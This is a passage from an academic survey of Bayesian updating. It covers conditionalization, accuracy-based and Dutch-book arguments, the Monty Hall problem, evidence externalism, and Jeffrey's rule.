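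Another way to close the gap is for the doctor to use the prior again in the afternoon to judge what to believe. Judged by the prior, conditionalizing is still the best plan, and it prescribes a credence of 0.6 after a positive result. However, the prior also gives credence 0.5 to a negative result, which the doctor now knows did not happen. Pettigrew and Briggs think it is unclear why anyone should defer to credences that leave out something they know. The doctor's new credence of 0.5 doesn't favor going back to the plan either. Calculated with that credence, staying at 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and moving to 0.6 has a worse score of 0.26.

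### Rationality at a single time

Some philosophers think no principle could close the gap, because rationality never requires a person's credences at one time to fit their credences at another. Sarah Moss has defended a view of this kind, and Hedden develops it in detail in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that your earlier beliefs affect what you ought to believe now only through their effect on your present state of mind. He also holds that your beliefs about what you believe at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about what other people believe.

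Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Suppose the duplicate in Los Angeles then learns something new. Conditionalization requires her to update from the original woman's credences only if she is the same person as that woman. Hedden thinks the duplicate can work out what to believe from her evidence without solving the problem of personal identity.

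If this is right, Lewis's betting argument loses its force. Hedden compares the doctor's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose the bookie adds a small bonus to each offer. The morning doctor then does better by accepting the first bets, whatever happens later, and the afternoon doctor does better by accepting the last one, whatever happened earlier. Each would prefer the other to refuse, and together they lose money. Hedden, like Christensen in his comparison with two people, sees nothing irrational in this.

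Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, explains why consistency over time seems valuable even if it has no value of its own. People don't store their evidence separately from their beliefs, so discarding their beliefs would usually mean discarding what they have learned. To test whether consistency matters apart from preserving what people have learned, Christensen imagines meeting a fish expert at a party with a device that finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. He thinks it would be rational to use the device with anyone even slightly better informed than he is. If keeping his own beliefs had some value in itself, a slight advantage might not be enough to justify the switch.

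Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that there is no general pressure to be consistent over time, but argue that there is such pressure in particular cases. Abelard Podgorski has objected that reasoning takes time and can be rational or irrational as a process. Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that there may be requirements on processes, provided they derive from requirements on single moments.

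### Conditioning a fixed prior on total evidence

Without requirements that link different times, it is harder to explain what is wrong with changing your mind at random. Hedden describes a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden's explanation of the mistake relies on Uniqueness, the thesis that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of opinion rational. If Uniqueness is true, the physicist holds a view that the evidence doesn't support most of the time.

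In the simplest version of Hedden's theory, there is one rational prior, P, which measures how plausible every proposition is before any evidence arrives. At any time, you should have

credence in H = P(H | your total evidence at that time)

Suppose the doctor's total evidence is K in the morning and "K and E" in the afternoon. Under the rule, the doctor's credence in H should be P(H | K) in the morning and P(H | K and E) in the afternoon. The second is what the doctor would get by conditionalizing the morning credences on E. So if the table correctly describes what K supports, the doctor should have a credence of 0.6 after a positive result, even though no rule directly connects the morning and afternoon credences. This match depends on the doctor not losing any evidence, and a later section discusses what happens when people do.

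The rule also works better after a mistake. Suppose the doctor wrongly moved to 0.5, and then an independent test with the same error rates also comes back positive. Conditionalizing from 0.5 gives about 0.69. Conditionalizing the fixed prior on both results gives about 0.77, the value the doctor would have reached without the mistake. *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, by Meacham, lists this as one of several reasons to consider such a rule. Meacham calls the fixed function an "ur-prior" and notes that philosophers have interpreted it in different ways, such as the credences a person should have without any evidence, or the person's own standards for judging evidence. The second interpretation doesn't require Uniqueness, but it requires some reason not to change one's standards.

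Uniqueness is controversial. Gideon Rosen has argued that reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence, as members of a divided jury do. Hedden replies that jurors also bring different background information, and that someone can fall short of the ideal without being unreasonable in the everyday sense. Nobody has found formal principles that pick out a single prior, so Hedden relies on less precise standards such as simplicity and explanatory power. Where these conflict, he recommends adopting a range of credences instead of a single one.

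Hedden's rule is only a limited defense of conditionalization. It doesn't derive the use of conditional credences from anything more basic, because it already defines the right response to evidence as the prior conditional on that evidence. It also doesn't support conditionalizing from whatever prior you happen to have. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 before the test, the second doctor, who starts at 0.01, should move to 0.6 after a positive result, instead of the 0.022 that conditionalizing from 0.01 gives.

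Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that matching your beliefs to your present evidence can be a mistake. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that may be cancer, and you have someone make a hundred exact copies of you, each with a harmless lump. If your evidence is now the same as each copy's, and you divide your credence equally among the people you might be, you should become almost certain that your lump is harmless, even though making copies doesn't affect your health. Schwarz thinks you should keep your earlier confidence that you are the original. Giving it up would predictably make your beliefs less accurate and let a bookie exploit you. For instance, after making a single copy, you would sell back for 60 cents a bet on your own past that you had bought for 90. A defender of Hedden could call this an unavoidable result of losing information,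 but Schwarz replies that nothing forces you to give up the earlier belief.

### Ignoring what the evidence rules out

Other philosophers have tried to show directly that the afternoon credence should be 0.6. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, propose that after learning E, you should minimize expected inaccuracy as calculated from your earlier credences, but count only the states of the world that are still possible. For the doctor, this means minimizing

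0.3 (1 − x)² + 0.2 x² = 0.12 + 0.5 (x − 0.6)²

The best choice of x is 0.6. Any strictly proper score gives the same answer, as in Greaves and Wallace's proof. Unlike their proof, this argument doesn't require a plan, because it applies only after the result is known.

The argument depends on leaving out the two "negative" cells. With all four cells included, the expected score is 0.24 + (x − 0.4)², which is lowest if the doctor ignores the test and stays at 0.4. Gallow therefore asks what justifies leaving those cells out if a person cares only about accuracy. The natural answer is that the evidence rules them out, but that appeals to a norm about respecting evidence, which the argument was meant to derive from the pursuit of accuracy. Alternatively, learning might just be a psychological event in which a person loses some possibilities, and which can't be called rational or irrational.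 Gallow objects that we then couldn't criticize someone who saw a bag blowing in the wind and became certain that Peru would invade China.

Gallow also points out that the remaining weights, 0.3 and 0.2, don't add up to 1, so the sum isn't an expected value and the usual reasons for maximizing expected value don't apply to it. Rescaling the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 would fix this without changing which credence is best. But the rescaled weights are the doctor's conditional credences, and using them would assume that the doctor should rely on those credences after the test.

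Leitgeb and Pettigrew have a second version for experiences that require certainty in E without removing any possibilities. It keeps all four cells in the calculation and selects the best credences among those that give E credence 1. If the Brier score covers only the four cells, the doctor should move to 0.55, because this rule adds the same amount to each surviving cell instead of multiplying each by the same factor. Gallow repeats an example from Levinstein in which the rule gives a bad result. You have credence 0.6 that a prize is behind the left door, 0.4 that it is behind the right one, and 0.05 in the unrelated claim that ghosts exist. When you learn that the prize is behind the right door, the rule requires you to raise your credence in ghosts to 0.32.

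### Learning as a change in what you value

Gallow's own proposal is that learning first changes what you care about. Just as tasting a food can give you a reason to value it, learning E gives you a reason to stop caring how accurate you would be if E were false. In those states, every set of credences now gets the same fixed score, k. The doctor's expected score becomes

0.3 (1 − x)² + 0.2 x² + 0.5 k

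Since k doesn't depend on x, the best credence is again 0.6. This is a genuine expected value, with weights that add up to 1, and it doesn't require the doctor to be certain of the result before updating.

Gallow argues that learning that some possibilities aren't actual is reason enough for the doctor to stop caring about them, even though they still have a credence of 0.5. The argument therefore still depends on a norm about evidence, which he acknowledges applies to what people should value and not directly to their credences. Gallow's argument also requires the score to be strictly proper before any evidence arrives, although the revised score isn't. He notes that two common arguments for strict propriety fail if values can change in this way, and looks to other arguments for particular scores, such as Pettigrew's defense of squared distance.

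Pettigrew adopted Gallow's solution in a book but later changed his mind. Pettigrew (2023), in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, defends the original argument with a method he adapts from Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran. It starts with your credences and the value of each outcome, and imposes conditions on how you combine them into preferences. Apart from some basic consistency requirements, there are three main conditions:

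- If one option is better in every state that the evidence allows, you should prefer it.
- If two allowed states are equally probable, a gain in one cancels an equal loss in the other.
- Describing the states in finer detail makes no difference.

Together these imply that you should rank options by the sum over only the allowed states. To see why, we can divide "ill and positive" into three parts and "not ill and positive" into two, each with a prior credence of 0.1. A credence of 0.6 improves the Brier score by 0.09 in each of the three parts, compared with a credence of 0.5, and worsens it by 0.11 in each of the two. The gains total 0.27 and the losses 0.22, so 0.6 is better.

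Pettigrew answers the worry about evidence by saying that people who value accuracy want their credences to be accurate in the actual world. If the evidence shows that a state isn't actual, doing well in that state doesn't compensate for doing badly elsewhere. This seems a good reply, but it has a drawback, which Gallow raised in the comments on Pettigrew's post. Suppose you have evidence that some miners are in shaft A, but you haven't taken it in and still think shaft B is just as likely. Pettigrew's principle requires you to act as if they are in shaft A, even if a cautious compromise is the better choice given your actual credences. Pettigrew accepts this, since he thinks people can have evidence they haven't yet responded to.

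These arguments all use the prior to weigh the possibilities that remain, though none simply assumes that the doctor should adopt the conditional credences. In each argument, "ill and positive" is still one and a half times as likely as "not ill and positive" after a positive result. Conditionalizing requires only that the doctor keep that ratio and become certain of the positive result. A doctor who has rethought how the two compare could accept everything Pettigrew and Gallow say about ignoring the other cells and still end up with a credence of 0.5 in illness.

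### Changing your prior without new evidence

Whether that doctor has made a mistake depends on whether people may change their priors without new evidence. Here "prior" means the underlying standards by which someone judges evidence, not just the credences they had a moment earlier. The accuracy argument against such changes relies on strict propriety, under which a doctor with credence 0.4 in illness expects any other credence, such as 0.5, to be less accurate. The doctor therefore has no reason to switch before the test.

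Ye, in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, accepts that accuracy is the goal, that scores should be strictly proper and that people should maximize expected accuracy. But she argues that they should also consider how accurate they will be later. Suppose you will visit a restaurant twice. The chicken salad is worth 1 to you, and the soup, which you have never tried, is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. On a single visit the salad is better, because its expected value is 1 and the soup's is 0. Over two visits, ordering the salad both times is worth 2, but trying the soup first is worth 3 on average, because you can order it again if you like it and switch to the salad if you don't.

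Ye thinks changing your prior can be beneficial in the same way. You have credence 1/2 in each of two possibilities, and God promises to tell you which is true if you first change your credences to 1/3 and 2/3. If you refuse, your expected Brier scores at the two times add up to 1. If you agree, your expected score is 5/9 at first and 0 once you know the truth. Lower scores are better, so switching is better overall by your original credences.

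Ye also gives more realistic reasons. People tend to be better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so changing your view may help you see what was wrong with the old one. A scientist who becomes confident in a theory may also work harder to test it. The scientist may need to actually have the new credences, because pretending to have them might not be as motivating.

An obvious objection is that the new credences don't fit the evidence you have when you adopt them. Ye replies that her argument is for people who already judge changes of belief by their expected accuracy. She adds that such departures from the evidence should become rarer as an inquiry goes on, since there is less left to discover. Still, her examples show that a belief can be useful to hold, not that it is reasonable. Konek and Levinstein's distinction between successful acts and fitting beliefs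 applies here, as it did to Emily and the children in the summerhouse.

Ye's argument for changing priors also applies only where your beliefs affect what you will learn, as she accepts. A doctor waiting for a laboratory result will usually receive it whatever the doctor believes, so changing the prior would make the doctor's credences less accurate in expectation without providing any new information.

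## When you cannot tell exactly what you have learned

The arguments for conditionalization assume that your possible pieces of evidence form a partition. If two of them can be true together, learning one and not the other may itself be informative. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem.

### The Monty Hall problem

A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You choose door 1. The host knows where the prize is and must open a different door that doesn't hide it. If the prize is behind door 1, the host tosses a coin to decide between doors 2 and 3. The host opens door 3 and lets you switch to door 2 if you want.

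You have learned that the prize is not behind door 3. Conditionalizing on that gives a credence of 1/2 in door 1, so there seems to be no reason to switch. But you have also learned that the host opened door 3. There was a 1/2 chance of this if the prize is behind door 1, whereas the host had no choice if it is behind door 2. Therefore

P(door 1 | host opened door 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

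Switching wins two times out of three.

The first calculation goes wrong because "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true if the prize is behind door 1, so they don't form a partition. A player who conditionalizes on whichever of them the host reveals always raises the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and can predict this before the game starts. A bookie can buy a ticket on door 1 from this player for 1/3 and sell it back for 1/2 after the host opens a door, for a guaranteed profit of 1/6. "The host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" do form a partition, and a player who conditionalizes on one of these stays at 1/3.

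### When the selection of evidence doesn't matter

Suppose you learn E and take into account that E is what you learned. By Bayes' theorem, your credence in each state w should then be proportional to

P(w) × P(you learn E | w)

Conditionalizing on E alone leaves out the second factor. This makes no difference if the chance of learning E is the same in every state where E is true, because the factor then cancels. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", because coarse evidence narrows the truth down to a set of states rather than a single one.

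The condition fails in the Monty Hall problem, where the chance of learning "not behind door 3" is 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 2. It holds if the host doesn't know where the prize is, opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and happens to reveal an empty one. This host has a 1/2 chance of opening door 3 wherever the prize is, so the right credence in door 1 is 1/2, even though the player sees the same thing as in the Monty Hall problem.

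Your credence should also depend on how the host chooses which door to open. If a host who knows where the prize is opens door 3 with probability q when the prize is behind door 1, your credence in door 1 after seeing door 3 open should be q / (1 + q). This is 1/3 if the host tosses a fair coin to choose, 1/2 if he opens door 3 whenever he can, and 0 if he opens it only when forced to.

Medical results raise the same issue. Suppose a laboratory loses a quarter of its reports at random. The doctor from the earlier example should still move to a credence of 0.6 after a positive report and stay at 0.4 if no report arrives. If the laboratory loses only positive reports, a missing report means that the test was positive, so the doctor should move to 0.6. If it withholds half of the positive reports for healthy patients but none for ill ones, the doctor should move to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75,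 after a positive report.

### Why you might not know your evidence

In all these cases, you can get the right answer by conditionalizing on whether a particular report arrived. This works only if you can tell whether it did. According to evidence externalism, you can have evidence without being certain what it is, so this remedy isn't always available.

Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, illustrates the view with an example from Timothy Williamson. If you look at a red wall in white light, you learn that it is red, but if you look at a white wall in red light, you learn at most that it looks red. In the second case, your evidence doesn't rule out that you are in the first, so you can't tell from it what your evidence is. Internalists reply that in both cases you learn only that the wall looks red. But this makes it harder to explain how anyone knows what color a wall is.

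Limiting evidence to facts about your own experience may not help. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, describes hearing a radio reporter with a British accent who pauses before the word "Singapore". You could learn that your experience has these features, or you could fail to notice them. Your possible evidence would form a partition only if you were certain beforehand that you would never miss anything of this kind.

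Lewis avoided the problem by assuming that your evidence describes your experience in full detail. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow finds this implausible because you can look at a night sky with 1,157 visible stars without learning how many there are. Even a full description needs to say that the experience included nothing else. Otherwise, a description of a deaf person's experience could also be true of a hearing person who saw and felt the same things.

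Williamson's other well-known example is a brief, distant look at a clock with no markings. Three claims about it cannot all be true:

- The most you learn about the hand is that it lies in some interval, say from 4 to 6 minutes past the hour.
- You have evidence that if the hand were at exactly 6 minutes, your look at it would not have ruled out every later position.
- Whenever you have a piece of evidence, you also have evidence that you have it.

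The first claim implies that you have evidence that the hand is not past 6 minutes. The third implies that you have evidence that you have this evidence. Together with the second claim, this implies that you have evidence that the hand is not at exactly 6 minutes, which is more than the first claim allows. Williamson rejects the third claim, while the philosophers Bernhard Salow and Robert Stalnaker reject the second.

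Internalists can also appeal to introspection. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and you look under one. If you find cup 1 empty, you also learn that you are now certain of this, which tells you that you didn't look under cup 2. Your evidence then forms a partition. Most externalists agree that people often have such introspective evidence, but deny that they always have enough of it to form a partition.

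### What conditionalizing costs if externalism is true

Suppose you are about to look at a wall that you know will look red. You have credence 0.5 that it is a red wall in white light (the good case) and 0.5 that it is a white wall in red light (the bad case). According to externalists, in the good case you will learn that the wall is red, but in the bad case you will learn nothing new.

If you conditionalize on what you learn, your credence that the wall is red rises to 1 in the good case and stays at 0.5 in the bad case. Your expected Brier score is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Conditioning instead on the fact that you learned this, or that you learned nothing, is more accurate. The bad case is the only one in which you learn nothing, so your credence falls to 0 there and rises to 1 in the good case, for a perfect expected score of 0.

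Conditionalizing also violates Reflection, because your expected posterior is 0.75 and your prior is 0.5. This is the same pattern as in Zollman and Dorst's coin example. A bookie can exploit it:

| Your gain or loss | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking, sell for 0.5 a ticket that pays 1 if the wall is red | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| If your credence stays at 0.5, buy for 1 a ticket that pays 2 if the wall is red | no bet | −1.00 |
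| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The bookie has to make the second offer only in the bad case. Gallow argues, for a closely related set of bets, that this doesn't require the bookie to know more than you do. To conditionalize, you need only be disposed to respond in a certain way when you have certain evidence, even if you don't know that you have it, just as someone can be disposed to get a headache after eating MSG without being able to tell that they have eaten it. A bookie can have a matching disposition to offer bets.

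Even more worrying, Salow found that people who conditionalize might be able to deceive themselves on purpose. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, but your credence is only 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and put it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows you that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty. If your total evidence is only that the ball isn't under that cup, conditionalizing raises your credence that you are popular to 1/2, whichever cup you are shown. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

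In a real game, you would remember which cup your friend lifted and keep your credence at 1/3. The example is a problem only for people who think you could lack this information. Salow takes it as a reason to reject externalism, but Gallow, who is undecided about externalism, concludes only that externalists should not conditionalize.

### A conflict within the betting argument

Gallow also argues that Lewis's betting argument counts against conditionalization when evidence can overlap. In a simplified version of his example, an object is equally likely to be a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. You will learn one fact about it, and a friend truthfully tells you which two facts you might learn.

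If the two facts you might learn are "green" and "blue", they form a partition, so by Lewis's argument you must conditionalize. If you learn that the object is green, your credence that it is a green sphere should rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The same is true if the two facts are "cube" and "sphere" and you learn that it is a sphere. But if the two facts are "green" and "sphere", the same responses would raise your credence to 1/2 whichever fact you learn, so a bookie could exploit you.

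To avoid a sure loss, your response to "green" must therefore depend on what else you might have learned. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually understand it, depends only on your prior and what you did learn. Gallow concludes that you can't defend this rule on the grounds that rational people avoid Dutch books, because the rule itself sometimes leads to one. You could restrict the rule to partitions, or agree with Christensen that a Dutch book over time doesn't show irrationality. You could also deny that evidence ever overlaps, but Gallow thinks it is perfectly reasonable to expect that you might learn something and might learn nothing.

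When evidence overlaps, infinitely many updating plans avoid a sure loss, so immunity to Dutch books does not single out one rule.

### Schoenfield's theorem

Schoenfield traces the problem for the accuracy argument to an easily missed step in Greaves and Wallace's proof. They score your response to E in every state where E is true, but you give that response only in the states where you learn E. These are the same states in the standard learning set-up, but not in the wall example. There, learning nothing amounts to learning a trivial truth, which also holds in the good case, where you learn something stronger.

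Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing you learn. Different possible Es may be true together, but exactly one L(E) is true, so these propositions always form a partition. An updating plan assigns one posterior to each possible E. Its expected inaccuracy is therefore the sum, over every E and every state w in which L(E) is true, of

P(w) × inaccuracy in w of the plan's response to E

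This has the same form as the sum in Greaves and Wallace's theorem, with L(E) in place of E. So, under any strictly proper score, the plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy is to adopt P( · | L(E)) when you learn E. That is, you should plan to condition on having learned E. This is the same as conditionalizing on E only if you are certain, for every E you might learn, that you will learn it if and only if it is true. Matthias Hild had already defended the same rule in 1998 with a Dutch book argument.

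Conditionalizing on L(E), the proposition that you learned E, makes you certain that you learned E. So if the rational plan is the one with the highest expected accuracy, rational people must be certain what they have learned, which externalists deny. Returning to the standard set-up doesn't help externalists, because E and L(E) are equivalent there, so conditionalizing on E also makes you certain of L(E).

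Changing the definition of "learning" doesn't help either. Schoenfield shows that if a plan responds to some other feature of your situation, the version of the plan with the highest expected accuracy makes you certain of that feature. This applies to rational plans only if they must maximize expected accuracy, which she doesn't argue. An externalist can reject that assumption, but would then lose much of the accuracy-based case for conditionalization.

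### Can anyone follow the best plan?

In the wall example, the best plan is to become certain that the wall is white if you learn nothing. One objection is that someone in the bad case cannot know that this part of the plan applies to them. Aaron Bronfman suggests comparing only plans that a person can competently carry out.

Schoenfield agrees that we have to exclude some plans, since otherwise the best plan would be to believe every truth. Her definition excludes them by requiring a plan to give the same response whenever you learn the same thing. Conditioning on having learned E meets this requirement because, like conditionalization, it is an operation on E. Greaves and Wallace were asking how an ideal reasoner would process information, and such a reasoner would already be certain of everything that E entails, though no real person is.

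She also points out that Bronfman's restriction is hard to state. If which plans count depends on your actual abilities, you may have no way of identifying the best plan. If it depends on your beliefs about your abilities, the results can be absurd. Suppose a parent reasonably but wrongly believes that, whatever the evidence, they will be certain that their child is the best player on the team. The parent would then be required to be certain of this even after seeing clear evidence that the child is mediocre. Whatever rule survives the restriction is also unlikely to be ordinary conditionalization.

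Schoenfield's comparison with logical consequences is not entirely convincing. An ideal reasoner can deduce from E whatever E entails, but E may not entail that you learned E. In the bad case, nothing you have learned lets you deduce that the wall is white. But externalists who favor conditionalization expect your credence to rise to 1 in the good case and stay at 0.5 in the bad one, so your beliefs must already respond to the difference between the cases. These externalists need to explain why that response could leave you at 0.5 but not take you to 0.

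### Planning for mistakes

Gallow thinks externalists should take seriously the possibility that people will fail to carry out their plans. He imagines a room with a screen that shows a number from 1 to 4 and four buttons arranged in a circle. Each button changes your credences in a way you have chosen. You try to press the button that matches the number, but your hands shake, so you sometimes press a neighboring one without noticing. The screen represents what you learn from experience, and the buttons represent your planned responses.

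Gallow's rule sets the credence in A that button e should produce:

Σ over f of P(A | experience teaches f) × P(experience teaches f | you press button e)

Suppose the four numbers represent four equally likely positions of a clock hand. You have an 80% chance of pressing the correct button and a 10% chance of pressing each of its neighbors. If you press button 2, you should have credence 0.8 that the hand is at 2, 0.1 that it is at 1 and 0.1 that it is at 3. You become certain only that it isn't at 4.

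Gallow proves that this rule has the highest expected accuracy of the plans he considers available. The result holds for any strictly proper score that adds up the accuracy of separate credences, where the accuracy of each depends only on the credence and whether the proposition is true. The rule also satisfies Reflection, so it rules out Salow's method of self-deception. If you are certain that you will make no mistakes, the rule is the same as conditioning on having learned E.

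In the wall example, suppose that in each case you have a 10% chance of giving the response you planned for the other one. The plans then compare as follows:

| Plan | Credence in red, response planned for the good case | Credence in red, response planned for the bad case | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 1 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Condition on having learned what you did | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
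| Gallow's rule | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Schoenfield's theorem assumes that you will follow whichever plan you adopt. Once we allow for mistakes, conditionalizing can do better than conditioning on having learned what you did, as externalists might hope, but in this example it does so only if the chance of a mistake is above 1/4. If that chance is m, the expected inaccuracy is 0.125 + m/2 for conditionalizing and m for the other plan.

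This result extends beyond the example. The general argument compares conditionalizing with a rival rule, which is to condition on having learned E and having identified it correctly. When there is no chance of a mistake and the two rules disagree, conditionalizing has strictly higher expected inaccuracy. Expected inaccuracy changes continuously with the chance of a mistake, so conditionalizing is still worse when mistakes are rare enough, provided each possible piece of evidence has positive probability. Externalism therefore conflicts with accuracy even if people occasionally misidentify their evidence.

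Gallow's rule still relies on an assumption that some externalists would question, namely that you will end up with one of the sets of credences you planned for, even if it is the wrong one. Gallow says he has no advice for people who might end up with credences they never planned to have. If people can misidentify their evidence, they can presumably also misjudge how they are responding to it, which would make it harder to apply the rule deliberately.

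### Which plans do you have to carry out?

Zendejas Medina accepts that conditioning on having learned E has the highest expected accuracy, but denies that you must do it. In poker, you might rightly plan to raise if you have the best hand. If you do have the best hand but the cards on the table suggest otherwise, you don't have to raise, because you haven't learned that the plan's condition is true. Similarly, in the bad case of the wall example, you have learned nothing, but you haven't learned that you have learned nothing, so you don't have to carry out your plan for that situation.

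On this view, someone who learns E should carry out the best plan for E, which may differ from the best plan for having learned E. Zendejas Medina derives this from two principles. The first is that learning E gives you no reason to change your preferences between plans for E, since it rules out none of the states where E is true. If you decided yesterday that a raincoat was better than an umbrella in the rain, learning only that it is raining gives you no reason to reconsider. The second is that once your evidence entails a condition, you should carry out your preferred plan for it.

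The last step is to show that conditionalizing is the best plan for E. A version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle lets you combine preferences about separate conditions. For example, if an umbrella is better than a raincoat when it rains, and sunglasses are better than a cap when it doesn't, then planning to take the umbrella if it rains and the sunglasses if it doesn't is better than planning to take the raincoat if it rains and the cap if it doesn't. Together with maximizing expected value, this principle implies that you should compare plans for E by their expected value conditional on E. Strict propriety then guarantees that the best plan is to adopt your credences conditional on E.

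Zendejas Medina also gives a version of the argument that does not mention accuracy. Suppose the doctor has credence 0.6 in illness conditional on a positive result but moves to 0.5 when that result arrives. A ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill is on sale for 0.5. Before the test, the doctor strictly prefers planning to buy the ticket after a positive result over planning to decline it, because buying has an expected value of 0.1 conditional on that result. After the result, the doctor thinks buying and declining are equally good, so the doctor's preferences no longer match the best plan for a positive result. Neither argument requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition.

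In the wall example, you learn only a trivial truth in the bad case, and the best plan for that truth is to have a credence of 0.5. But that truth also holds in the good case, so the evaluation includes a situation where you would have learned more and would not use the plan. Schoenfield objected to the same feature of the original proof.

Zendejas Medina replies that the two approaches answer different questions: how best to respond to E, and how best to respond to having learned E. The first seems closer to what people mean by evidence supporting a belief. The fact that it is raining, for example, hardly supports the claim that you have evidence about the weather. This is a good defense of conditionalization as an account of evidential support, but someone who conditionalizes in the wall example still has an expected inaccuracy of 0.125 and can still lose 0.5 to the bookie. Zendejas Medina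 acknowledges that, if externalism is true, conditionalizing can't always be the best thing to do from your own perspective.

Zendejas Medina also differs from Gallow about ideal reasoners. Gallow's rule leaves ideal reasoners certain of their evidence if they know they will follow their plans correctly. Zendejas Medina thinks even such reasoners can be unsure what they have learned, simply because their evidence might not settle it.

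### Judging a rule across many situations

Another rule, which Hedden and Meacham discuss, is to condition a fixed initial prior on your total evidence. In *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Das (2018) argues that accuracy can't justify this rule without a similar assumption, namely that it is rational, before you have any empirical evidence, to be certain that your evidence will always be true and that you will always have perfect introspective access to it. This conflicts with the externalist view that evidence can include facts about the outside world. Even if externalism is false, Das is pessimistic about justifying the rule by accuracy.

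Meehan and Zhang accept that conditionalization does not always have the highest expected accuracy in a particular learning situation. They defend it by instead adding up a rule's expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those in which people can't tell what they have learned. They prove that conditionalization has the highest total of any rule that satisfies a condition they call global evidential constancy.

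The wall example gives an idea of how adding up can favor conditionalization. Suppose a rule has to give you the same credence x that the wall is red whenever you start at 0.5 and learn nothing, regardless of what else you might have learned. We can consider three situations. In the first, as before, you learn nothing only if the wall is white. In the second, you learn nothing whatever its color. In the third, you learn nothing only if it is red. When you do learn the color, you become certain of it and add no inaccuracy. The total expected Brier score is then

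0.5x² + [0.5x² + 0.5(1 − x)²] + 0.5(1 − x)² = x² + (1 − x)²

This is lowest when x is 0.5, as conditionalization requires. A credence of 0 is perfect in the first situation, but it does badly enough in the third to cancel that advantage.

The answer depends on which situations we include. Without the third, the best value of x would be 1/3. Including every situation makes sense if we want one rule that responds to evidence the same way everywhere. It is less persuasive for someone who knows they are in the first situation and could use a different plan there. That person might reasonably ask why accuracy in other situations should affect what they believe now.

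### Judging credences from the outside

These responses all allow your evidence to depend on facts you can't detect, but most of them still use your own prior to calculate expected accuracy. Beddor argues in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that externalists should go further. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations, whether or not the believer can tell. Beddor applies this idea to priors by averaging their accuracy over such situations, and also aims to justify conditionalization in terms of reliability.

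For example, suppose there are two relevant situations and it is raining in one of them. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an average Brier score of 0.41, and a credence of 0.2 has an average of 0.34. The best credence is 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Averaging scores over a finite set of situations is the same as calculating an expected score with a prior that treats them as equally likely. If the score is strictly proper, that prior is therefore the most reliable. Beddor doesn't require people to have it, but he suggests that a justified prior should be about as reliable as the person is capable of making it.

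This gives a reason to criticize a prior that is coherent but wildly wrong, which the expected-value and dominance arguments don't. If white walls in red light are rare in the relevant situations, it also explains why you should start out confident that a wall that looks red is red. With a prior of 0.99, the expected inaccuracy of conditionalizing in the wall example falls from 0.125 to about 0.01. Conditioning on the fact that you learned what you did would still have an expected inaccuracy of 0. A more reliable prior therefore reduces the difference in expected inaccuracy between the two rules, but doesn't settle the disagreement between them.

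## Uncertain evidence, false evidence and evidence of probability zero

Conditionalizing makes you certain of your evidence, but a doctor might see a test result only in poor light, or might misread it. Also, if the test measures something on a continuous scale, the exact value the doctor records may have had a prior probability of zero, so the ratio formula gives no answer.

### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose the doctor glimpses the result in poor light, and their credence that it is positive rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In principle the doctor could conditionalize on a full description of the glimpse, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey doubted that anyone could describe such an experience precisely enough. He started instead from the change it makes to your credences over a partition E₁, E₂ and so on. For any other proposition H, his rule is

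new P(H) = Σ new P(Eᵢ) × old P(H | Eᵢ)

The doctor's credence in illness becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the glimpse had made the doctor certain of a positive result, the rule would give 0.6, the same as conditionalizing.

Jeffrey's rule follows from the probability axioms and rigidity, the assumption that the experience doesn't change your credences conditional on each member of the partition. Rigidity is reasonable if the glimpse bears on the illness only through the test result. It fails if the doctor also notices that the patient looks pale.

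Jeffrey's cases also show that you can't always conditionalize on the strongest proposition you are certain of. In an example from Rescorla, you have credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is neither. Another proposition, H, has a probability of 1/2 if the vase is green and 0 otherwise. After a look in dim light, you are certain that the vase is blue or green, and 99% sure that it is green. Conditionalizing on "blue or green" would give H a credence of 0.25, but Jeffrey's rule gives 0.495, which is clearly better. Rescorla concludes that conditionalizing on a proposition is appropriate only when becoming certain of it causes all the changes in your other credences.

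### Order and background beliefs

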